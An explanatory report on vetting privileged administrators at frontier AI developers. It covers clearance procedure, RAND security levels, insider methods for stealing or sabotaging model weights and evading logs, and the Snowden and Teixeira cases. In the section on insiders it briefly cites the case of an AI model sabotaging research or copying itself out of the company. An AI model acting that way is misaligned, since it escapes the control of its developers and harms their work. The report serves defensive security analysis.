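# Vetting privileged infrastructure and security administrators at frontier AI developers

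## Who are privileged administrators, and what does vetting them mean?

A privileged administrator is a person whose permissions let them read, change or switch off computer systems in ways ordinary users can't. At a frontier AI developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains the most capable models, they include the staff who run the machines used for training and the staff who secure them. Vetting means checking a person's identity, history, finances, conduct and foreign ties, both before they get access and while they have it. Governments use investigators and government records to vet the people who run their secret networks. AI developers are private companies and have no such investigators and no right to those records.

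### Training clusters and model weights

A training cluster is a set of linked machines used to train a model. Thousands of specialised chips do the arithmetic, a fast network carries intermediate results between them, shared storage holds the data, and scheduling software decides which job runs where. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model if they also know its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that producing a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with an already trained model costs half a cent or less.

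The weights are held in several places at once. During a training run they are spread across the memory of the chips, and the software periodically saves a copy, called a checkpoint, to storage so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. Afterwards, copies go to the servers that run the model for customers, and researchers load others for experiments. RAND counted five settings in which a developer has to protect the weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, lists the tasks that need direct access to the weights: training, inference (running the finished model), fine-tuning (training it further) and research into the model's internal workings.

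Frontier model weights take up terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice than a stolen memo. Know-how is harder to contain. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, observes that some of the ideas behind a model can be passed to an outsider in one short conversation.

### The people who run and guard them

System administrators keep computer systems working. A job advertisement for one from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles personnel policy for the US government, listed servers, cloud platforms, storage, operating systems, security controls, disaster recovery and incident handling. Much of the work is routine. The junior specialist in OPM's *Standard Position Description IT Specialist GS-2210-09* sets up accounts for new users, helps people who cannot log in, keeps records of software licences and spends a quarter of their time on routine security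 duties. The specialist in OPM's *Standard Position Description IT Specialist GS-2210-11*, two grades up, is responsible for installing, managing and troubleshooting the systems themselves.

Site-reliability engineers do related work by writing programs that keep a very large service running, instead of managing each machine by hand. Google invented the title in the 2000s. At an AI company, these engineers push changes to thousands of machines at a time, watch for failing hardware, restart training runs from the last checkpoint and take turns on call at night. Their automation needs wide permissions, and anyone who can edit it in effect holds those permissions too.

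Security staff do several jobs. Identity managers control what each employee can access. Monitoring staff collect logs and look for unusual behaviour. Incident responders take over when something has gone wrong, often with emergency permissions broader than anyone's everyday access. A few security staff investigate their own colleagues. An early 2024 OpenAI advertisement, described in MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*, sought someone to combine data from various sources, run discreet inquiries with the legal and personnel departments, and help close the gaps they found. Explicit counter-intelligence roles at frontier AI firms are more recent. According to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, they have appeared in the last couple of years, and most pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

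Many of these people have root access or its equivalent. Root is the Linux account with full control of a computer's operating system, including its files, accounts and logs, and most clusters run Linux. Somebody with root access can read every user's files, not just their own. They can also create new accounts and alter the record of having done so, unless the logs also go to a machine outside their control. An identity manager may be able to grant root access without ever logging in as root.

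The group of privileged administrators can change quickly. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites one source as saying that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure. Any vetting scheme has to keep up with reassignments on that scale.

### How a person becomes an insider

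An insider is someone with authorised access who uses it to cause harm. Insiders often act by choice, because they want money, hold a grievance or serve a cause. Some took the job in order to steal, which RAND calls candidate placement and lists among 38 ways of getting at model weights. Others act under pressure, because somebody has found out about a debt, an affair or a relative abroad and used it to threaten them. Still others are deceived into thinking they are helping a colleague or chatting with an acquaintance. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that OpenAI has given its staff a scenario involving this kind of deception, in which a spy with a child keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work.

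An outsider who steals an administrator's password is not an insider in this sense, though the two may look alike in the logs. RAND noted that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from such impostors. Thiergart and colleagues also class an AI model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the company as a distinct form of insider threat, one that no background check could address.

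RAND's 32 interviewees broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk and deserve significant effort, though they disagreed about much else. Public cases at AI companies are few and contested. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Straits Times reported that he pleaded not guilty on 6 November. His lawyer pointed out to the press that the charge falls under a recording statute and alleges neither theft of trade secrets nor work for a foreign state. On the prosecution's account, he needed access to a meeting room and to an AI search tool meant for OpenAI's employees. He did not need control of a server, so the case is weak evidence about administrators in either direction.

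### Four kinds of vetting

"Background check" and "clearance" are loose words in everyday use, and people apply them to four different things.

An employer's background check is a private arrangement between a company and an applicant. A commercial screening firm typically checks the applicant's identity, past jobs, degrees and criminal record, and the company decides how to interpret the results.

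A suitability decision is the government's judgement, as an employer, of whether a person's character and conduct meet the standard for federal work. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, explains that agencies make "suitability" determinations for the competitive civil service and "fitness" determinations for contractors, intelligence jobs and certain other positions. Some of these jobs are positions of public trust, in which misconduct could damage the government's work even though the holder sees no classified information.

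A security clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information. Its level depends on how much harm a leak could do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. A further designation, Sensitive Compartmented Information, gives people who already hold Top Secret access to particular compartments. Before an eligible person can see specific information, the sponsoring agency must also grant the clearance, and the person must have a validated need to know that information.

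Continuous vetting replaces a fresh investigation every few years with automated checks of records on people who have already passed. Walsh and colleagues list the categories: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records, and matters specific to an agency. Riskier jobs get more checks. The alerts are automated, but people decide how to respond. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, staff at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency first check whether an alert is valid, then investigators gather facts, and the outcome may be help with a problem, suspension or revocation. Continuous vetting can catch problems years earlier than periodic reinvestigation. Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) gives the agency's example of a clearance holder with a fugitive warrant for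 attempted murder and assault, whom the system picked up five and a half years before the next scheduled reinvestigation. But the checks can only find what has been recorded, and a quiet approach from a foreign intelligence service may leave no record at all.

### Grading the job and clearing the person

Before a US agency investigates anyone for a job, it grades the position by the harm its holder could do, a step called position designation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of National Security Positions* (2015), agencies assign one of three sensitivity levels to any position whose holder could materially harm national security. The holder of a noncritical-sensitive position could cause significant or serious damage, the holder of a critical-sensitive position exceptionally grave damage, and the holder of a special-sensitive position "inestimable" damage. Agencies determine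 the level with a common procedure, which DCSA's *Position Designation System (PDS) and Position Designation Tool (PDT)* explains. The result determines the type of investigation, and therefore the depth of vetting.

A post can be critical-sensitive without access to secrets, and several of the other grounds in the regulation would fit an administrator at an AI developer fairly well. These include the ability "to act independently without detection" to compromise critical infrastructure, and unlimited access to and control over proprietary information whose disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage. According to guidance on STIG Viewer (2020), a site that republishes the Defense Department's technical security rules, the two most common criteria in the department were the level of clearance and whether the holder had system-administrator access.

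The word "independently" matters because a company can reduce the harm one administrator can do alone by requiring a second person's approval for every dangerous command. It can do this without learning anything new about the administrator. The regulation's reasoning also applies more widely than the regulation itself, which binds federal agencies and which they may extend to contractors' posts. An administrator at a private company with no government work has no designation under it.

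Clearing the person then takes up to six steps, in Walsh and colleagues' account:

1. An agency makes a conditional offer and, where the job needs a clearance, sponsors the applicant. A cleared contractor can also sponsor its own staff. Nobody can apply on their own behalf.
2. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire and, for some posts, gives fingerprints.
3. The agency runs first checks on identity, citizenship, credit and police records. Some agencies then allow a provisional start or an interim clearance.
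4. An investigator verifies the answers, collects records and, for the more sensitive posts, interviews the applicant and people who know them. DCSA conducts more than 95 per cent of these background investigations.
5. An adjudicator in the hiring or sponsoring agency weighs the file against common guidelines and decides. Agencies differ in the risks they accept, and some add a polygraph or a medical or psychological examination.
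6. The agency enrols the successful applicant in continuous vetting.

An initial Top Secret clearance in industry took 243 days, according to the Defense Department's latest figures as reported by ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers. Initiating the case took 20 days, investigating it took 97 and adjudicating it took 126. Adjudication takes longer than investigation, so hiring more investigators would shorten only part of the wait. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that agencies missed their timeliness goals in nearly every phase and that average times for initial Top Secret clearances lengthened between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

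### RAND's security levels and the question of who goes first

Much of the vocabulary for security at AI developers comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then defined five security levels by the class of attacker each should withstand. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The right-hand column below gives examples of the staff-related measures that RAND added at each level.

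| Level | Attackers that the system should withstand | Measures concerning staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Regular compulsory training; drills to find careless employees |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An insider threat programme; a channel for reporting risks |
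| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | An advanced insider threat programme; occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised physical access for everyone; personal protection for people who handle sensitive material |

RAND's security scale first covers insiders at SL3. RAND warned that they are among the biggest risks for a system that stops at SL2. In 2024 it judged that no one could yet achieve SL5, the top level, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some held that the number must drop to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The number matters for vetting because investigating a few dozen people takes far less work than investigating a whole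 engineering department.

Thiergart and colleagues, whose target for 2028 or 2029 is SL5, propose a private scheme of five Sensitivity Levels for staff. They leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough against states. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump directed agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and these partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting".

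If government help with vetting takes the form of clearances or anything like them, AI staff will compete with one another, and with officials, soldiers and defence contractors, for clearance capacity, the number of investigations and decisions that the government can complete in a given time. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, argued that vetting help would be particularly valuable for foreign employees, so that they can go on working at the frontier. One could also make a case for the researchers who understand the methods, or for the executives who know the plans. Whether administrators should go ahead of all of them depends on whether they are the insiders who could do the most harm and whether vetting would identify the dangerous ones among them.

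## What can an administrator do that a researcher or an executive cannot?

Software enforces every limit on an ordinary user of a computer system, and somebody maintains that software, its settings and the machine it runs on. When a researcher requests a file of model weights, a storage service checks a list of permissions and grants or refuses the request. This check applies however broad the researcher's permissions are. Administrators maintain the machine, the service and the list, so they can often get the file without going through the service, add a name to the list, or delete the record of a request.

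An administrator's powers differ in kind from those of a researcher or an executive, but administrators are not necessarily the people who could do the most harm. A thief also has to know what is worth stealing, and large companies usually divide these powers among several teams, so few administrators hold all of them.

An administrator already has permissions that an outsider would have to gain through an attack. RAND's 2024 list of 38 ways to steal model weights gives a rough idea of how large that advantage is. Eleven of them involve stolen credentials, flaws in access controls, or ways around those controls, such as a forgotten backup. Only five come under human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion, planted recruits and pressure on the company itself, but RAND stressed that insider threats are part of many of the other categories too.

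### Reaching data beneath the application

A chat service returns text to customers and never gives them the weights. But the program has to load the weights into memory to work, and somebody with root access to the machine can in principle read that memory and the underlying disks. Encrypting the files only partly prevents this, because the running program needs the key. An administrator may also know of copies that everyone else has forgotten. RAND gives the example of Uber, where attackers found backups of user data in a less secure environment. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a folder of old checkpoints.

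An administrator who can write to storage could sabotage a model by altering training data or a saved checkpoint without submitting the change for review. If the next model then performed slightly worse, its researchers might spend weeks looking for a mistake in their own methods.

Better chips could take away some of this power. Thiergart and colleagues want the specialised chips in a training cluster to be able to block the host machine from reaching their memory, whatever software the host is running. In their March 2026 draft, they judged that commercial products still fell short of this. Memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on a protected area of the host's main processor, and the vendors' threat models exclude physical attacks.

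### Creating and borrowing other people's access

An identity manager can open an account, add someone to a group or reset a colleague's password. These are routine tasks, so misuse is hard to spot. RAND observed that the way administrators get into other users' accounts is often more neglected, and less secure, than the normal log-in. If an administrator steals something this way, the logs show the colleague's name. A spare account may also keep working after the company dismisses the person who set it up.

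Attacks by outsiders show how much an attacker can gain from an administrator's access, though not how often staff abuse it. In 2022 Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that included teenagers, breached Okta, a company that manages log-ins for other firms. According to RAND, the breach gave the group access to 366 companies.

An administrator who controls accounts can also undermine two-person control, the rule that a sensitive action needs two authorised people, by using two accounts to supply both approvals. RAND insisted that nobody should be able to skip the second approval, whether through a built-in override, direct access to the files or a flaw in the software. That requirement doesn't stop someone from giving the second approval through a colleague's account, so the rule depends on who manages the accounts. An administrator who wanted to cause disruption could instead revoke everybody's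 access at the worst moment, and the company would have to restore it before repairing anything else.

### Changing software on many machines

A researcher can start a job on thousands of chips, but when the job ends the machines should go back to how they were. The engineers who maintain a training cluster can change what every later job runs on, because their automation copies any change to each machine.

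The clearest examples again come from outsiders. Attackers tampered with the products of one software supplier, SolarWinds, and through them reached Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and several US government departments, including the Pentagon. The destructive program NotPetya took passwords from one machine's memory and reused them on others. RAND cites estimates that it caused more than $10 billion in total damage.

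An administrator at an AI developer could crudely sabotage a training run by wiping the machines partway through. A subtler saboteur might introduce a small error into a shared mathematical library, which would degrade every model trained before somebody noticed. A thief might put a back door into the standard software that each new machine starts from. RAND proposes countering such tampering by frequently comparing the running software with a protected reference copy, but this shifts the concern to the people who maintain that copy.

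RAND's 2024 report covers only theft and leaves out the protection of a model's integrity and availability, so its 38 attack vectors cover little of what a saboteur could do from inside. Thiergart and colleagues include integrity and availability in their objectives, alongside confidentiality. That seems the better basis for judging administrators, because their advantage over everyone else is greatest in sabotage.

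### Altering or silencing records

Companies investigate insiders largely from logs, and administrators maintain the logs. An administrator with enough control can delete an entry, stop a machine from recording, or make an alert less sensitive. A deleted entry may leave a visible gap, but a recording system that was turned off temporarily for an upgrade and never turned back on looks like ordinary neglect.

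An administrator's ability to hide their actions makes their other powers more dangerous. If a company discovers within a day that someone has copied its weights, it can change passwords, call the police and perhaps recover the copy before it spreads far. If it discovers tampering but can't trust its records, it may not know which checkpoint was the last clean one, and may have to discard months of training. An administrator who can use someone else's account and edit the logs could also frame a colleague.

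Researchers rarely have this power, and executives have it only indirectly. An executive could order staff to stop keeping certain records, but those staff would know about the order.

The defence is to prevent administrators from altering the records of their own actions. In 2024 RAND called for logs at SL2 that can be added to but not edited, and for hardware protection at SL4. At the fourth level of its own scale, RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights (the methods and know-how behind AI models) adds the much older precautions of compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, because irregularities tend to surface when the person who normally runs a system is away.

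### Acting when normal approvals lapse

Systems that normally require approval can usually be used without it in an emergency, because waiting for a second person at night could leave customers without a service. Engineers call this "break glass" access, after the fire alarm. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of defence, a few people may have this access, sometimes along with every relevant encryption key. RAND was particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses so many defences at once.

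Some people with privileged access are not administrators. RAND's examples include legal departments and law enforcement as well as the engineers who run the systems, and it warned that some of these departments know little about technology and are easier to attack. A company that vetted only its technical staff would miss a lawyer with emergency access to the same keys.

Administrators can also create an emergency. RAND describes attackers who disrupt an important service, expecting staff to hurriedly connect outside equipment to a system meant to stay isolated. An administrator on call could cause a fault and then repair it themselves. Copying a lot of data looks normal during a recovery, and colleagues are likely to approve requests quickly while the service is down. The repair might also include a malicious change that stays in place for years. At SL5, RAND's solution is to keep the service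 down rather than break the isolation, which would be expensive for a company with paying customers.

### What security staff know

Security staff may have less direct control over machines than infrastructure engineers, but they know how the company would detect a theft. A monitoring analyst knows which activities trigger an alert and which alerts colleagues dismiss as noise. An investigator knows who is under suspicion and could warn that person or steer the inquiry towards somebody else. Even without permission to read the model weights, either one could help another insider steal them with much less risk of being caught.

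Decoys show how much depends on this knowledge. A security team may place a fake copy of the weights on a server that nobody has a reason to visit, so that any attempt to open it raises an alarm. RAND advised that most employees should neither know about these decoys nor be able to look them up. The staff who plant them necessarily know where they are. (RAND added that many experts think decoys ineffective anyway.)

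Some security tools also give whoever controls them access to many machines. SentinelOne, a product that monitors computers for signs of attack, needs extensive permissions on every machine it protects. In 2022 an attacker tricked an Uber employee into giving up credentials, got into the company's SentinelOne portal, and used it to run code on more machines.

A recruit in the security team can tell a foreign intelligence service whether its other recruits are in danger, which no researcher could do. Robert Hanssen, whom RAND cites as a spy who claimed a purely financial motive, worked in counter-intelligence at the FBI.

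Stronger security also means more people in this position. For SL3, the first level meant to withstand insiders, RAND asked for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. At a hypothetical developer with 4,000 employees, that would be 200 people. Most would see only part of the defences, but the company would have to decide which part each person saw.

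### How the roles compare

The table below assumes a developer with ordinary corporate controls. Its entries are judgements based on the powers described above, not measurements.

| Role | Reach | Ability to conceal | Knowledge of what is worth taking | Authority to overrule others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure administrators | Very wide: machines, files and often accounts | High, if they also control the logs | Partial: they know where things are, less often which ideas matter | Little on paper, more during an outage |
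| Security staff | Varies: wide for identity managers, narrow for many analysts | High: they know what the company monitors | Partial: they know what the company guards most closely | Can block access and direct investigations |
| Researchers | Their own projects, often including weights | Low on computer systems, high in conversation | Very high | Little outside their own team |
| Executives | Little directly, a great deal through subordinates | Moderate: an order looks legitimate but has witnesses | High on plans, uneven on methods | Very high |
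| Ordinary engineers | The code and data for their own product | Low | Limited | Little |

Executives have more authority than administrators. Two of RAND's 38 entries work mainly through a company's leadership. In one, an outsider gains a financial or legal hold over the company, for instance as an investor who promotes a partnership that gives the partner legitimate access. In the other, some or all of the leaders knowingly agree to provide access, often covertly and for payment. Because the access is authorised in both cases, it need not trigger an alarm. RAND's fourth security level therefore includes vetting investors and others in positions of influence.

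An administrator can copy the model weights alone. Most executives who wanted to take the weights would need a subordinate to copy the files. The subordinate might refuse or report the request, but one who trusts the executive may comply without suspecting anything.

Ordinary engineers have the least access, but AI tools may be expanding it. RAND warned in a 2026 report that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase can suggest passages from files that its user has no permission to open. In 2025 security researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let an attacker extract source code and passwords from private projects.

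### Ideas that fit in a conversation

Administrators lose much of their advantage when the secret is an idea short enough to convey in a conversation, a few lines of code or a glance at a screen, to use RAND's examples. A researcher can explain a new training method over dinner without root access, and the conversation leaves no log that would need to be altered.

These ideas can be worth more than a set of weights. Stolen weights give a thief one model that is ready to run, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief later trains. RAND reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who learned the technique before publication would not have gained a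 model, but could have made all its own language models far more usable. The rival would still have needed chips, data and capable engineers, so the value of a stolen idea depends on who receives it.

RAND based its assessment on the views of 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten contributed separately. The workshop participants consistently gave human intelligence the highest priority, and they worried about careless talk at conferences and social events as well as deliberate spying. The experts also judged that even amateurs could exploit former employees. A company can withdraw an administrator's permissions on the last day of work, except for any hidden accounts, but it cannot remove what a researcher remembers. The assessment rests on expert opinion rather than a count of thefts, although leaks through conversation would probably be hard to count.

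Researchers are clearly better placed than administrators to steal small, valuable ideas, but the comparison is less clear for larger ones. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much for anyone to memorise, but an administrator could copy all of it. The administrator might not know which parts mattered, but a buyer with good researchers could work that out. RAND also points out that many techniques can't be kept within a small research group, because engineers and IT staff need to know them to put them into practice.

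RAND's main remedy is to divide ideas into compartments so that no single insider can obtain the full set. However, an administrator of the systems that the compartments share may be able to read all of them. At its fourth level, RAND therefore wants the operating system, or the software beneath it, to prevent even privileged users in one compartment from opening another's files. Without such a barrier, an administrator might give away all of the company's knowledge with no explanation, while a researcher might give away only one part but explain it very well.

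### Researchers with administrators' permissions

At many research organisations, researchers have some of the administrator's powers that the comparison so far assumes they lack. They need to run unfamiliar code, inspect a model's internal workings and fix failed jobs at short notice, and it's quicker to give them broad permissions on the cluster than to make them wait for an administrator. A researcher with root access to a training machine has the same access as an administrator to the operating system beneath its applications, and can alter any records kept only on that machine.

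RAND found in 2024 that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals, gave users full access to the weights. At SL2, RAND accepted that the whole relevant development team would have access. When it defined the insiders a company should be able to withstand, its example of someone with significant access was a senior member of the research team, not an administrator.

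A person does not need to be an administrator to expose a large amount of data by accident. In 2023, Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data to the public through an access token that covered more than they meant to share. The data included backups of employees' computers, with passwords and keys, and more than 30,000 internal messages.

This weakens the claim that administrators are uniquely dangerous, but doesn't overturn it. Broad permissions on a cluster don't usually let a researcher create accounts for the whole company, change every machine's software or edit logs held elsewhere. A researcher whose permissions do allow these things is effectively a privileged administrator. To find out who holds the five powers, a company would do better to examine what each account can do than to rely on job titles.

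RAND's SL3 benchmark set limits on how many people should have access to the weights. Up to 100 people could run their own code on them, with a limit on how much data came out. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. These were ceilings for a well-defended company in 2024, not counts of who had access at any real company. The limit of 100 is well above the low tens that some of RAND's experts wanted.

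A company might name 20 people who may copy the weights but overlook an identity manager who can add another. RAND partly anticipated this by applying the same safeguards to anyone who edits the code that controls access. A more recent draft by Thiergart and colleagues would confine direct work on the weights to isolated enclaves that run only tested and signed code. That would prevent even the most senior researcher from running an unapproved program there, but it would also give considerable power to the people who test and sign the code.

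## What do the Snowden and Teixeira cases show?

Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira are the standard examples of the harm an IT worker with a security clearance can do. Snowden ran computer systems for the National Security Agency (NSA) and gave a large collection of its documents to journalists in 2013. Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified reports with friends on the chat service Discord until his arrest in April 2023. Both had passed the vetting for Top Secret clearance, but only Snowden clearly used an administrator's powers, and he also used other methods.

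### Snowden's jobs and vetting

Most of what the public knows about Snowden's vetting comes from the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016). The review is hostile to Snowden and partly second-hand. To avoid interfering with a future trial, committee staff did not interview Snowden or his NSA colleagues, and instead spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. Much of the published text is redacted. No court has tested the review's claims. Prosecutors charged Snowden in June 2013 with theft of government property and two counts of disclosing secret information, but he flew to Russia that month and has stayed there.

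Snowden first got a Top Secret clearance in 2005, when a language research centre at the University of Maryland sponsored him. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the one adverse item investigators found was that someone who knew him did not recommend him for access to secrets. A counsellor recommended him without reservation, he passed a polygraph, and he went to work at the centre's reception desk. Within months he was a contractor administering systems for the CIA, which hired him as an employee in August 2006 for an entry-level post in telecommunications and IT support.

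Snowden did not get on with his managers. At his first foreign station, a supervisor recorded six counselling sessions with him between October 2007 and April 2008. He tampered with the software for his own performance review by changing the font, and later flew home for medical appointments after the CIA refused to let him leave early. His supervisors recommended that he not return.

The CIA's concerns then failed to reach NSA because of bad timing. In March 2009 an NSA contractor, Perot Systems, sponsored Snowden for a job as a systems administrator. On 31 March NSA's security office looked him up in Scattered Castles, the clearance database that the intelligence agencies share. It found nothing against him and approved him on 7 April. About three weeks after that check, the database had a new entry on him, the nature of which is redacted, but it did not alert NSA. In 2010 Dell, which had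 bought Perot, tried to move him to a CIA contract. The CIA saw the entry and refused him access to its information. Dell put him on leave for three months, found him a job that needed no clearance, and in early 2012 sent him back to administer NSA systems, this time in Hawaii.

Snowden's periodic reinvestigation was due in the same period. US Investigations Services, a private firm working for OPM, finished it in May 2011 and reported nothing adverse. After the leaks, the government's counter-intelligence office reviewed the firm's work and called it "incomplete". According to the House Intelligence Committee's summary of the faults, the investigators never tried to verify his employment at the CIA or speak to his supervisors there, took his word about a past security violation, and used only the two character references he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

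In October 2013 the Justice Department joined a whistleblower's lawsuit against the firm. The department's own complaint, filed in January 2014, accused the firm of passing at least 665,000 unfinished investigations to the government as complete between 2008 and 2012. The firm's parent company settled in 2015 by giving up its claim to at least $30 million in payments. The government did not say whether Snowden's file was among the 665,000.

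Before moving to Hawaii, Snowden also took a polygraph on counter-intelligence questions. The first attempt was inconclusive, and NSA's security staff obtained no further information from it. He passed the second.

### How he collected the documents

In Hawaii, Snowden's duties included moving large numbers of files between internal servers. On 12 July 2012 he began copying files for himself. The House Intelligence Committee described several methods he used, none of which needed advanced skill.

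Snowden started with two programs for downloading web pages in bulk, which NSA kept on its network for administrators' legitimate use. He wrote short scripts that listed page addresses in order and let the programs fetch everything, from NSA's internal sites and from those of other intelligence agencies. Next he used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' personal network drives. Some belonged to people deciding on a job he had applied for, and he searched those for the hiring files. He also asked several colleagues for their security credentials, which let him open documents he could not reach from his own account. One of those colleagues later lost his clearance and resigned.

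Snowden disputes the part about credentials. In an online question session in January 2014, he wrote that he had never stolen a password or tricked "an army of co-workers". His memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019), explains the whole collection differently. He recalls building a system called Heartbeat, with his managers' approval, that gathered documents from the agencies' internal sites into one place for staff to read, and he writes that nearly everything he later gave to journalists came to him through it. In both his account and the one he disputes, software that NSA allowed an administrator to run collected most of the documents.

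Snowden also had to get the files out of the building. NSA Hawaii was replacing desktop computers with simple terminals connected to a central server. To save money, it let staff use old desktops as terminals, and Snowden requested one. He needed no special approval because such machines were common there. The next steps are redacted, but the committee wrote that the arrangement created a loophole, that Snowden knew what the network logged, and that he wanted a machine from which he could copy files to removable media.

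In March 2013 Snowden left the administrator's job to become an analyst with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. He told the *South China Morning Post* that June that he had taken the post to get access to lists of machines NSA had hacked. The new job let him read more documents, but his new desk lacked the kind of computer he needed to copy them, so he drove twenty minutes to his old desk after hours. He flew to Hong Kong in May. Booz Allen reported him to NSA on 5 June, the day *The Guardian* published the first article.

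The published evidence doesn't show how many documents Snowden obtained by each method. Most of the volume probably came from bulk downloading, and many of the pages were presumably open to any employee with the right clearance. He used his administrator's privileges to reach colleagues' drives. He obtained some of the most sensitive material through the analyst's job, which he got by changing employer.

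### The disputes over number, motive and harm

Snowden is usually said to have taken 1.5 million documents. The House Intelligence Committee wrote "more than 1.5 million" in its summary and "nearly 1.5 million" in the body of the review. *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), which the committee published when it released the declassified text, gives "an estimated 1.5 million". The count covers two classified networks and excludes 374,000 blank documents that he downloaded from an army message system.

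The larger doubt is whether Snowden took everything he touched. General Keith Alexander, who ran NSA at the time of the leak, told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2014 that the agency had no accurate way of counting what Snowden had taken. It could count what he had touched or might have downloaded, which came to more than a million documents. Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who received the files, spoke of nine or ten thousand top secret documents. These numbers may all be right, since they measure different things. By August 2016 the press had published or cited less than 0.1 per cent of the official total, which works out to fewer than 1,500 documents.

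Snowden and the House Intelligence Committee disagree completely about his motive. *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016), which announced the committee's unanimous vote, calls him a disgruntled employee rather than a principled whistleblower. The committee's main evidence is the order of events. In June 2012 Snowden installed an update that crashed servers at several NSA sites, and a manager sent administrators a sarcastic email about it. Snowden replied to everyone, copied in an executive several levels up, and received a reprimand. The mass downloading began within weeks. Snowden has said his breaking point was Director of National Intelligence James Clapper's testimony to Congress, but Clapper testified in March 2013, eight months after the downloading started. The committee also found no sign that Snowden had complained to any oversight official about surveillance, although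 he claims to have raised concerns with more than ten people.

The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics vehemently denied these conclusions. In Common Dreams (2016), Barton Gellman, another journalist to whom Snowden gave documents, had already attacked the unclassified summary as one-sided and "contemptuous of fact". Some of the committee's own evidence supports Snowden's side. A colleague from an earlier posting remembered him saying, long before the quarrel over the update, that the government had overreached on surveillance, though another colleague remembered him having no qualms about the legality of NSA's work. The committee mocked his claim to have left army training with broken legs, but conceded in a footnote that untreated shin splints can progress to stress fractures. It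 also acknowledged that the main statute on intelligence whistleblowers did not explicitly forbid reprisals, though it believed that other rules protected him.

He may have had both motives, and a grievance may have led him to act on a political opinion. Anyone vetting him would have found the grievance more easily, because his managers had put it in writing.

Estimates of the harm Snowden caused depend partly on which documents the reviewers assessed. The House Intelligence Committee wrote that most of the documents concerned military and intelligence programmes and had nothing to do with anyone's privacy, that the agencies lost sources of intelligence that had saved lives, and that repairs would eventually cost billions of dollars. The committee's supporting examples are almost entirely blacked out. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents to establish the worst possible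 damage, assuming that an adversary might hold them, while the intelligence agencies assessed only a small subset. A reader who believes Snowden's claim that he never shared the full set will think the Defense Department's method greatly overstates the harm.

Snowden's defenders also point to benefits. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that Congress had never authorised the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, the programme described in *The Guardian*'s first article, and Congress ended it that year. The committee did not weigh that against the damage in its review. Who is right hardly matters for vetting, because an AI developer would want to know in advance if an administrator was prepared to copy everything, whatever the reason.

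### Teixeira's post and the warnings about him

Teixeira's case is less disputed because he pleaded guilty. The record comes from a criminal investigation led by the Justice Department and a separate inspector general's investigation of his unit, which the Department of the Air Force announced in *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure*.

Teixeira enlisted in September 2019 and served at the 102nd Intelligence Wing on Cape Cod. His title was cyber defence operations journeyman, and in practice he provided IT support for the wing's classified systems. He had held a Top Secret clearance with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information since 2021. His job required him to work on machines connected to JWICS, the Top Secret network shared by the military and the intelligence agencies, where any logged-in user could search for and open many intelligence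 reports. Prosecutors said he opened hundreds of classified documents unrelated to his work. At first he typed out passages for his friends on Discord, and later he took printed documents home and photographed them.

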